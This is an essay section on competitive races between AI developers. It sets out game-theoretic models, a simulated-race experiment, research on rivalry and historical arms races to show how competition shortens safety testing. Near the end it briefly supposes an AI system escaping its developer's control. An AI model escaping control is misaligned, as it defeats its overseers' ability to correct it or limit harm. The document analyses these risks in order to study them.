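With a safety speed of 0.5 and net profit growth of 0.2, racing makes profits grow by 20 percent a year instead of 10. The extra growth is worth having only if the yearly hazard is below $0.5\times0.2=0.1$, or 10 percent. At a discount rate of 30 percent, pacing is worth 5 years of current profit. Racing is worth 6.7 years at a hazard of 5 percent and 3.3 years at a hazard of 20 percent.

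Above a higher cutoff, $(1-g)\alpha$, a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never will. If a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, this cutoff is 25 percent, because a leader that slows to the safety speed gives up 25 points of that growth. In return, it escapes the hazard until the rival catches up.

| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
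|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing only |
| 10% to 25% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 25% a year | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Between the cutoffs, a leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do. In the pacing strategy, a leader at the threshold slows to the safety speed, and a leader somewhat above it pauses. The follower races until it catches up, and then both keep to the threshold. The follower's racing is part of the cooperation because it adds no danger while the follower is behind, and the sooner the follower catches up, the more attractive waiting is for the leader.

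Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a leader on the threshold with a small lead. If the leader races from the start, its future is worth 0.345 per unit of initial profit. If it slows down and the follower catches up and keeps racing, it gets 0.340. If the follower slows down too, the leader gets about 0.370 under the same assumptions. Slowing down therefore gains about 7 percent if the follower cooperates and loses under 2 percent if it doesn't, so the leader should slow down if it thinks the follower is at least 17 percent likely to cooperate.

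A leader won't wait if safety research has fallen too far behind. With the growth rates above, a hazard of 15 percent and a discount rate of 30 percent, two level firms would pause for up to about a year while safety caught up. If safety needed longer than that, they would race. A leader would wait no longer than they would, because it could lose its lead. Firms will accept a longer pause when the danger is greater, up to about 2.3 years at a hazard of 30 percent.

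The longest pause is also longer when firms are more patient. At the 15 percent hazard, it rises from a year to about a year and a half when the discount rate falls from 30 to 22 percent. The discount rate has no effect on the cutoffs in the table when the hazard is constant, but it does affect which region the firms are in when the hazard grows during the race. Fudenberg and Koh summarise a growing hazard by an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. Suppose racing adds two percentage points to the yearly hazard every year. At a discount rate of 30 percent, the effective hazard is 8.3 percent, so the firms can only race. At 22 percent, it is 10.6 percent because more patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years, and pacing becomes possible.

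All this assumes that firms can see each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also models a case in which a new capability stays hidden until its developer deploys it after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices, it has a lead that the rival cannot close. At a hazard of 15 percent and a discount rate of 30 percent, the firms can keep pacing only if the lag is shorter than about 1.8 years. If the hazard is 11 percent, just above the lower cutoff, the limit falls to four months. Above the upper cutoff, they can pace however long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working within a company, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten or remove the lag.

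Two simplifying assumptions affect how far these results apply to AI. The first is that hidden capabilities cause no danger until the developer deploys them, although a company's internal use of a model can also do harm. The second is that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they cannot speed it up during a pause or slow it during a race by diverting staff and computing power.

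### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people respond to their position in a race. They recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

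At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

These payoffs make even a tiny lead very valuable. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who made just one Unsafe move against a Safe rival could expect about 103. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 percent, slightly more than if both always chose Safe, but only 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent.

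Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, but from the second round on, people in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it did not. They added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first participants behaved. People in that group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than people in the other two.

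The results on position come from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns without a prior hypothesis. In the clearest pattern, a player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just played Unsafe (a log-odds increase of 0.607, p = 0.002). Each step of lead cut the odds by about a quarter (a log-odds decrease of 0.296), but the evidence for this effect is weak. Its p-value was 0.048 in a specification that adjusted for the player's first move, and without that adjustment the estimate was -0.238 (p = 0.113).

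The estimate of -0.296 also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. Adding up the coefficients gives the following estimates for the other cases.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | -26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | -8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

The leader's restraint disappears after its own Unsafe move. The change from the first row to the third is statistically significant (interaction = 0.466, p = 0.011), but the figures in the lower three rows are rough because each is the sum of several uncertain estimates.

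One explanation is that players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals, so people inclined to choose Unsafe were more likely to be leading. In a simpler model that omits the interaction terms and the first move, players who were further ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Support for the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development therefore depends on the statistical model used.

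The rules may also have produced part of the effect. Since a setback could hit only players who won or tied, someone who expected to lose could play Unsafe without risk and earn more in every round. A follower in a real AI race would have no such protection from a catastrophe.

Fernández Domingos and Han measured risk-taking, not planning horizons. The whole session lasted about 20 minutes and participants learned their final earnings only at the end, so nobody chose between money now and more money later. Every participant also had a rival, which means that the experiment cannot show how people would have played without one. (Researchers have since repeated it with language models as the players.)

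### Does a lead buy time for safety?

If close rivals hurry, a developer with a large lead should be able to take its time. The theory of patent races gives this idea some support. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects its behaviour at most in the first stage.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, applies a similar argument to countries. It warns that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese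 companies from training models on the outputs of American ones. It also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the American lead is large. These policies would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

A national lead gives an individual company less room to slow down than a lead of its own would. If American developers were two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory, Anthropic and OpenAI could still be weeks apart, and each would have the same reason to hurry. The lead would mainly help the American government, which could slow all its developers together without letting China overtake them.

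A lead also runs out quickly once a developer pauses. A developer that is six months ahead and pauses for three months has three months left, provided the follower keeps its old pace. If the follower doubles its pace during the pause, it covers six months of ground in three and draws level. The longest a developer can pause without falling behind is its lead divided by the factor by which the follower has sped up, so a follower moving three times as fast would catch up in two months.

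Followers can speed up by learning from the leader's released models without repeating all the work behind them. Anthropic says this is partly how Chinese laboratories have stayed close. AI that helps with research could also speed up every developer. If both developers doubled their speed, a follower six months behind would reach the leader's present capability in three months, so half the lead would be gone before anyone paused.

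How much a lead lengthens a planning horizon depends on when the safety work pays off. The developer in the earlier example has a 10 percent discount rate and a 50 percent yearly hazard of losing its place. If no rival can overtake it while a lead lasts, a safety benefit of 100 has the following value today:

| Benefit arrives after | No lead | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 74 | 95 | 95 |
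| Three years | 17 | 21 | 45 |

A six-month lead adds a good deal to the value of tests that pay off within that time, but very little to the value of research that takes three years. Even with the two-year lead, the three-year project keeps less than half its full value. These figures assume that the developer keeps its lead, but pausing to run the tests would use up some of the time that protects the longer project.

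It is less clear that leaders would use a lead to improve safety at all. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader never stops racing if safety is too far behind. Even when the hazard is high enough to rule out permanent racing, a leader above the threshold may do best to race a little further before pausing. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, leaders put in about 1.5 units of effort out of 2, although in theory anyone two or more points ahead could have put in only 1. They may have been guarding against a comeback, and an AI developer that cannot see its rivals' unreleased models has the same reason to keep racing.

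A developer can give up a head start for the sake of safety, as Anthropic did, at a commercial cost, when it delayed Claude in 2022. Some developers now promise to pause only under conditions that include being ahead. This limits what they could lose by keeping the promise, but it leaves close rivals free to continue.

Trying to get ahead in order to slow down later also creates risks before anyone has a lead. If several developers adopt this plan, each has another reason to race, because only the leader will be in a position to pause. They may all cut back on safety work in the meantime, and if they stay close together, none of them gets the lead that was supposed to justify the cuts.

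## Being aware of a race, whatever one's position

A comfortable lead gives a developer time for safety work only if its hurry comes from fear of losing its place. Developers may also hurry partly because they know there is a race. A developer two years ahead may still rush its tests if its staff hear about rivals every day, while a follower that has never thought of itself as racing may take its time, even though it knows others have better models.

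The table shows what would happen if only one of the two mattered. The followers in it are close enough to catch up.

| Developer | If only position matters | If only exposure matters |
|---|---|---|
| Secure leader, hears of the race daily | Long tests, long-dated safety work continues | Short tests, long-dated safety work shrinks |
| Secure leader, rarely thinks of a race | Long tests, long-dated safety work continues | Long tests, long-dated safety work continues |
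| Close follower, hears of the race daily | Short tests, long-dated safety work shrinks | Short tests, long-dated safety work shrinks |
| Close follower, rarely thinks of a race | Short tests, long-dated safety work shrinks | Long tests, long-dated safety work continues |

We can tell which explanation is right only by looking at anxious leaders and relaxed followers, and the frontier of AI has few of either. The leading developers are closely matched and constantly hear about one another, so both explanations predict that they will hurry.

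Learning about a rival can also be a good reason to shorten a planning horizon. In the earlier example, tests that cost 30 bring a benefit worth 74 today to a patient developer without rivals. Suppose that developer learns of a distant rival and estimates the hazard of being overtaken at 10 percent a year. The benefit falls to 55, so the tests are still worthwhile, and they remain so until the hazard reaches about 30 percent. If the developer skips the tests while still believing the hazard is 10 percent, its expected loss of position doesn't explain the decision, but race exposure might.

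### What turns a competitor into a rival

Psychologists have studied a similar idea, which they call rivalry. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw (2010), in *The Psychology of Rivalry*, define it as a relationship that makes beating a particular opponent matter more, even when money, reputation and other objective stakes are the same. Rivalry can be one-sided. To measure it, they asked student sportswriters at American universities to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly their own basketball team felt a rivalry with each of the other teams in its conference. The final sample was 362 writers at 71 universities. Players and coaches at 11 universities gave very similar ratings.

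Rivalry seems to be more than general competitiveness, because the particular pairing of teams explained 50 percent of the variation in the ratings. Differences in how competitive teams are in general explained about 5 percent, and differences in how much everyone wants to beat them explained about 26 percent. The rest was disagreement among raters. Oregon State's writers, for example, gave the University of Oregon a 10, although they gave their opponents 5.5 on average and Oregon received an average of 5.25 from its opponents.

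Rivalries were stronger between teams that were near each other, had similar records, had met often and had won about equally often. The balance of wins over the teams' whole history predicted rivalry better than the balance over the last three seasons. A rivalry can therefore outlast the close contest that produced it, and a developer that has pulled far ahead might still feel that it is in a race. Position also mattered somewhat, since weaker teams tended to feel more rivalry towards strong teams than strong teams felt towards them. This makes anxious leaders rarer and the two explanations harder to separate.

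OpenAI and Anthropic fit the description of likely rivals well. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, both companies are based in San Francisco, and they have sold competing models for years.

### Cheating, haste and legacy

People seem to break rules more readily against a rival. *Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,788 matches in Serie A, Italy's top football league, and counted teams from the same city as rivals. Referees showed an average of 6.03 yellow cards in matches between rivals and 4.25 in other matches. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how close the teams were in the league table and in recent form, so the teams' current positions don't seem to explain it. But referees may simply be stricter in local derbies.

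An experiment avoids that problem. Students at Ohio State University believed they were playing a game with a student from another university, and could try to earn 80 cents instead of 40 by sending that student a false message. Half of them lied when they thought the other student was from the University of Michigan, Ohio State's traditional rival, compared with only 12 percent when they thought the student was from one of two universities of similar academic standing. The money at stake was the same in both cases. With only 65 students in the comparison, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

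In a second experiment, people imagined that they owned a car dealership and were selling equipment to a competitor. When the competitor was a rival, 56 percent misled the competitor about another offer, compared with 33 percent when it was not. This is weaker evidence for an effect of exposure alone, because the two versions of the story differed in both history and position. The rival was an evenly matched competitor of 20 years' standing, and the other competitor was a newcomer.

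In these studies people dealt with the rival directly, whereas an AI developer often only reads about one. Kilduff and co-authors suggested in *LSE Business Review* that reading a news article about a rival company may be enough to make people want to win at all costs. *Whatever it takes*, another abstract of the same research, reports that just thinking about a rival made people behave less ethically. The football matches and the two experiments don't test whether thinking about a rival is enough. Telling a lie for 40 cents also doesn't show that someone cares less about the future.

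*On Rivalry and Goal Pursuit* (Converse and Reinhard, 2015) bears more directly on planning horizons. Its seven studies compared how people think about rivals and other competitors. With a rival in mind, people saw a contest as part of a longer story and cared more about their long-term legacy. They were also less cautious, preferring attack to defence, starting sooner and relying more on spontaneous judgement. Converse said in UVA Today's *'Hoos vs. Hokies* that people thinking about a rival tended to pass up a chance to practise before a task. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) also reports that rivalry increased risk-taking, in archival data and in a laboratory experiment.

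Practising before a task is a little like testing a model before release, since both take time now and help later. Rivalry may therefore shorten preparation while making people think further ahead about their reputation. The two effects may be connected, because when Converse and Reinhard made people more concerned about their legacy, those people also became more eager.

For AI developers, this means that exposure could shorten tests without reducing long-term safety work, contrary to the simple prediction in the table. Concern for legacy can be a reason either to fund safety research that takes ten years or to skip it, depending on whether a developer wants to be remembered for making superintelligence safe or for building it first.

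### Meeting old rivals by chance

Programming contests come closest to an experiment that varies exposure while holding position fixed. In *When Rivalry Backfires*, Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2026) analysed contests held between 2002 and 2019 on Topcoder, a platform where programmers solve problems against the clock. Topcoder randomly assigned contestants to virtual rooms of about 18 people, so a programmer could face old rivals in one contest and strangers in the next. They measured rivalry by how often two programmers had met in the past year, how often they had finished almost level and how long they had been neighbours in the rankings. They adjusted for each programmer's current skill and for how strong and how closely ranked the others in the room were.

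One standard deviation more rivalry in the room raised a programmer's score by 4.3 points on average, or about 2 percent of the typical score, but the effect depended on what the programmer stood to lose. In the full model, a programmer of average skill gained about 2 points if there was little risk of moving to a different status level, but lost about 4.6 if a demotion was close. If something similar holds for AI developers, the effect of exposure depends on position, and reminders of a rival would do the most damage to the work of a developer that is afraid of losing its position.

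As in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulated race, though, everyone knew that they were competing, so the comparison is between more and less intense rivalry and can't show what would happen without a race. Points also fell as time passed, and a wrong solution received none, so a higher score could come from working faster or from checking more thoroughly. And the programmers had 75 minutes to write their solutions, which leaves no room for work whose benefits come years later.

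### The German bomb

Historical cases involve much higher stakes and longer plans than experiments, but they lack random assignment. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of fear that Germany would build one first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of the danger. Many of the scientists who joined the project had fled Germany or countries it occupied. They knew how good German physicists were and assumed Germany had a head start.

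In 1942, just as the American effort was becoming an enormous industrial programme, the German army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. German physicists continued on a small scale, mainly trying to build a reactor. For most of its existence, the Manhattan Project was therefore racing against a country that had largely given up on building a bomb.

In November 1944, the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project around the end of that year after learning that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the laboratory tested its first bomb in July. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the work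 than between the German surrender and the use of the bomb in August.

The start of the project shows that believing in a race can make people hurry even when their rival is barely competing. But the scientists also believed they might be behind, and this false belief about their position could explain the hurry without any separate effect of being aware of a race.

The hurry to build the bomb after Germany's defeat looks more like people still acting as if they were in a race after it had ended. But there are other good explanations. The United States was still at war with Japan, and Roosevelt and Churchill had discussed using the bomb there as early as September 1944. The government had also spent close to $2 billion and wanted a result that would justify the expense, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

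Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory began to look further ahead once they had finished most of their part of the work. In June 1945 a group of them wrote the Franck Report, which warned that a surprise attack on Japan with the bomb could lead to a nuclear arms race. Their colleagues at Los Alamos knew about the same war and possible rivals, but were working to a deadline. The urgency of people's own tasks may have affected their planning horizon as much as their knowledge of the race did.

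### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more long-range missiles than the United States. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made this seem plausible, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In June 1961, American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September, after studying satellite photographs, they lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four. The United States had dozens, and a far larger force of bombers.

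This is often told as a case of panic without cause, but the panic is just what one would expect if people respond to the position they believe they hold. President Eisenhower's behaviour fits that explanation. He heard as much about the race as anyone, but secret reconnaissance flights had given him reason to doubt the gap, and he resisted calls for a crash programme. (He also disliked high spending, which would have led him to the same conclusion.)

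The American missile build-up continued after the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union disappeared, which suggests that awareness of a race can affect even the leader. By late 1961 the Kennedy administration knew that the United States was well ahead, yet by 1967 the country had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. If the build-up had been only a response to being behind, that knowledge should have slowed it more than it did.

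But a secure leader can have long-term reasons to keep building. The administration wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack, and the Minuteman, in its underground silo, was more likely to survive one than earlier models. The administration could also expect the Soviet Union to catch up eventually, which happened around the end of the decade. The air force and its supporters in Congress wanted even more missiles, whatever the Soviet Union had. The continued fast buildup after 1961 could therefore be explained by awareness of a race, by a long planning horizon or by domestic politics.

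### Talk of a race

Politicians and executives now talk about AI as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated this talk as a possible danger, separate from the danger of an actual race. The risks they considered included developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) went further and argued that talk of an AI arms race is based on a mistaken view of the risks and creates new ones.

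Talk of a race can shorten testing even if it doesn't affect how anyone inside a company thinks, because people also use it to argue against rules that would require tests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and AI firms use the race with China to argue for light regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, for instance, he said that America would beat China through innovation and should not burden its developers with European-style rules.

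A race can also begin because one side believes it is already under way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, recount that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. They argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. If they are right about China, the United States would be racing a rival that is not making a comparable effort, as it did with Germany during the Manhattan Project. That project was secret, so it could not provoke Germany by announcing a race, whereas China's leaders can hear an American president declare that whoever wins AI wins, as Donald Trump has.

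People may talk about a race because there is one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept part of this explanation, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI. If that is the whole explanation, close competition produces both the talk and the hurry, and banning the word "race" would change nothing. But people can also race without good reason. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the situation to chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their play shows only what they think they are doing, which may not benefit them.

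Testing whether talk matters by itself requires changing the words and leaving the incentives alone. Liberman, Samuels and Ross did this in *The Name of the Game* (2004), a study that did not involve AI. Students played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The payoffs were always the same, but about two thirds of the students cooperated when it was called the "Community Game" and about one third when it was called the "Wall Street Game".

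In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Ellingsen and colleagues later found that the effect of such names disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the move. This suggests that the name changes what people expect from each other more than what they want. A change in expectations could be enough to keep AI developers racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of a leader with a small lead, the leader does better by slowing down if the follower is at least 17 percent likely to cooperate. If talk of a race lowered the leader's estimate of that likelihood from 30 percent to 10, the leader would keep racing, even though the technology, the danger and both firms' positions had not changed.

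### An experiment with AI developers

None of these studies tested AI developers or measured how long people were willing to wait for a benefit. An experiment could do both. Each participant would run a simulated AI company and decide before every release how many weeks to test. They would also divide a safety budget between work that produces benefits in the next round and work that produces them five rounds later. The rules would state the company's lead and the exact chance of being overtaken in each round, and a computer would draw the result at random using that chance. Between rounds, half the participants would read news about rival AI companies, and half would read news of the same length about another industry.

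The news could not affect the odds, so any difference in testing time or budget would have to come from exposure to it. With a computer as the rival, participants would also not have to guess what another person will do. Such guesses seem to be how a game's name affects play in the prisoner's dilemma, and a second version with human rivals could show how much they add.

The experiment would need to include both secure leaders and close followers, since the question is whether exposure makes even a secure leader hurry. Detecting a moderate effect of the news, 0.3 standard deviations, with the usual 80 percent probability would take about 175 people in each of two groups. Detecting a difference of that size between leaders' and followers' responses would take about 350 in each of four groups, or 1,400 people. Far fewer people than that decide on releases at the leading developers, so most participants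 would have to be students or engineers from other companies.

A developer could run a smaller experiment on its own staff by randomly choosing which teams receive daily reports about competitors, then comparing how much testing each team plans. Teams that receive the reports would share some of the news with the others, so the comparison would probably understate the effect.

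## Facing several rivals instead of one

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of rival A and level with rival B. It can't tell where it stands against rival C, which hides its unreleased models and may be three months ahead or nine months behind. If both are equally likely, the developer leads C by three months on average, but a plan based on that average would fit neither case.

A developer with a single rival can describe its competitive position with one number, but this developer needs three, one for each rival. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe for two firms, a leader slows down, a follower races until it catches up, and level firms advance together at the speed of safety research. This developer leads A, is level with B and may be following C, so the strategy implies different behaviour for each rival and no clear course overall.

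The rival the developer worries about most can also change quickly. If that is B today and B's next training run fails, A becomes the nearest known threat and the developer seems to have six months to spare. If C then releases a model better than anyone expected, the developer is behind. Each piece of news could change how long the developer is willing to test its own model, even though that model hasn't changed.

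Three months of extra testing would leave the developer three months ahead of rival A, three months behind rival B, and either six months behind rival C or six months ahead of it. B could offer to pause for the same three months, which would keep the two level, but A would gain three months on both, and the developer still wouldn't know whether it was ahead of C. B has the same worries about A and C, so the developer's pause wouldn't reassure B much either.

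Having several rivals also shortens a developer's planning horizon because the hazards add up. The patient developer from the earlier example has a discount rate of 10 percent. Suppose each rival has a 20 percent yearly hazard of overtaking it, and the developer loses its safety benefit if any of them does. A benefit of 100 in three years then has the following value today.

| Active rivals | Total hazard | Value today | Tests costing 30 |
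|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 74 | worthwhile |
| One | 20% | 41 | worthwhile |
| Two | 40% | 22 | not worthwhile |
| Three | 60% | 12 | not worthwhile |

With three active rivals, an agreement that neutralises one of them raises the value only from 12 to 22. The developer needs agreements with two before the tests are worth running. This result depends on the rivals advancing independently. If a newly published training method would let all three overtake the developer at once, facing three is little worse than facing one.

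Promises to pause are harder to trust when there are more rivals. If each rival independently has a 50 percent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 50 percent with one rival, 25 percent with two and about 12 percent with three. A single holdout can undo an agreement, but only if it is close enough to the lead. Rival A could keep working at its present pace through a three-month pause without overtaking anyone, whereas C might already be in front. Larger agreements are possible, such as the naval treaty that five powers signed in 1922, but the members need to know which outsiders are close enough to undo them. It is also unclear how a promise like OpenAI's, to stop competing with a rival project and assist it, would work if several projects were equally close to building AGI.

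### Less effort each, more effort in total

More rivals don't always make each competitor try harder. Economists often model a contest as a lottery in which players spend as much as they like on tickets for a prize of 100. A player's chance of winning is its share of all the tickets, and nobody gets their spending back. A player who spends $x$ while the others together spend $Y$ can expect a profit of

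$$100\,\frac{x}{x+Y}-x.$$

If $N$ players each choose the best response to the others, each spends $100(N-1)/N^2$.

| Players | Effort per player | Total effort | Expected profit per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

When two players each put in 25 units of effort, one more unit raises a player's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth exactly one unit. If a third player joins and also puts in 25, one more unit raises that chance by only 0.89 points, so all three cut back to 22.2. Total effort still rises because the newcomer adds 22.2 and the other two reduce theirs by only 5.6 combined.

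In such a contest, a developer might reduce its effort after a new rival enters, even as the total effort of all developers rises. An observer who watched only that developer might conclude that the race had become calmer. A developer's own effort is the better guide to its planning horizon, but total effort matters more for when somebody first reaches a dangerous capability.

Players spend more when effort affects the odds more than it does in a lottery, but each can still spend less as rivals join. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a general formula for such contests. If doubling a player's spending multiplies its odds by about 2.8 instead of 2, two players spend 37.5 each and three spend 33.3 each. Spending per player falls by 11 percent, the same as in the lottery, but the three players' combined spending equals the entire prize.

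Total effort also rises if players can see one another's spending. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), three players who choose at the same time together spend two thirds of the prize's value, but they spend 79 percent if they move in turn and see what earlier players spent. Early movers spend more to discourage those who follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, seeing a rival's progress helps firms hold back, because they share a danger and can respond to each other's restraint. Whether openness reduces racing therefore depends on how competitors can use the information.

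### When the alternative to speed is safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, as the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

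A small change to the lottery shows how this can happen. (It is simpler than their model, because it ignores the date of arrival.) Each firm puts a share $s$ of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe equals $s$. A catastrophe destroys the prize of 100 and costs every firm another 50. The best choice for each firm is then

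$$s=\frac{k}{k+1.5},\qquad k=\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

| Firms | Share put into speed, and chance of catastrophe | What the race is worth to each firm | What a firm expects if it drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25 | -12.5 |
| 3 | 31% | 7.7 | -15.4 |
| 5 | 35% | -4.3 | -17.4 |

As in the lottery, extra rivals reduce what a firm gains from speed. For a given division of resources, that gain falls by 36 percent as the number of firms rises from two to five. The gain from safety falls more, by 60 percent, because a firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins, which happens half the time with two firms and a fifth of the time with five.

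The last row also illustrates the most troubling result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which is that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI. The critical level in the example is four, so five firms race although each would prefer that nobody built AGI. When asked why such firms would race, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, "Because other firms are racing." A firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe the others caused and would give up its chance of the prize.

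The critical number also determines whether it is safer to restrict the firms' resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, extra resources can also lower the risk, because the firms spend part of them on safety, but above the critical number they raise it. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This policy would be risky if the government misjudged whether the number of firms was above the critical number.

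### How Gan's labs respond to more rivals

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat fragmentation as more firms dividing the same pool of resources. In Gan's model, each additional lab instead brings its own computing power, and labs still race harder as their number grows.

| Labs | Value of a month needed to wait | Compute for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
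| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a lab makes the labs race harder because each has one more rival from which it can take the prize and bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. With four labs, research already uses the maximum compute allowed in the model, so adding a fifth has no further effect.

The second reason depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so each lab's research is less dangerous when there are four labs than when there are three. Gan also considers the case where each lab's research is equally dangerous regardless of the number of labs. The value of a month needed to wait is then about 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 7.5 percent again with five. Five labs each race a little less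 hard than three would, but together they create more danger. This is much closer to the lottery, in which players ease off while the total rises.

The models differ mainly in what holds a competitor back. In the lottery, it is the effort a player must spend whether it wins or loses. In the model with a speed and safety budget, it is the lost chance to make one's own AGI safe, which matters less as the chance of winning falls. In Gan's model, the only drawback of research for a lab is danger, and how much of that danger the lab counts depends on how the total grows with the number of labs. AI developers face all three. Chips are expensive, which fits the lottery, but a developer that has already bought them can only choose how to use them, which fits the speed and safety budget of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

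They also disagree about whether one firm's restraint spreads. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to go slower can lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, a small slowdown is less likely to spread when there are more labs. With two labs, the other always slows down as well. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times as large as the business each lab keeps anyway, and with four, only if it is more than eight times as large. Below those levels, they speed up if they have compute to spare.

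### Letting a rival go first

More competition could also lead firms to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, studies two firms that can release an AI system now or test it and decide later. Releasing early wins a larger market share. It also reveals whether the system is safe, and because the two systems are similar, the rival learns something about the safety of its own.

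If internal tests are perfect, nobody learns anything new from a release, and the firms would earn most if both waited. Competition can still push both to release early. This is more likely when their systems are similar, because a head start is worth most when the rival's product also turns out to be safe. If internal tests are poor and the systems are nearly identical, the firms might earn most if both released at once, but each would rather let the other find out what goes wrong.

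The firms release too early when the systems are least likely to be unsafe. As that likelihood rises, each firm leaves the experiment to the other, and eventually neither would release even if they acted together. Between these extremes, what Choi and colleagues call the fear of missing out can also lead to early release, because each firm would wait if the other did but releases if it expects the other to release.

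A long testing window is therefore weaker evidence of a long planning horizon than it seems, because a developer may be waiting for a rival to take the risk. With several rivals, a developer would have more chances to learn from others and more reason to fear that someone will release first. The model has only two firms, so it can't show which effect would be stronger. It also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm, which is reasonable for a faulty product but not for a system that has escaped its developer's control.

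### Experiments with more than two players

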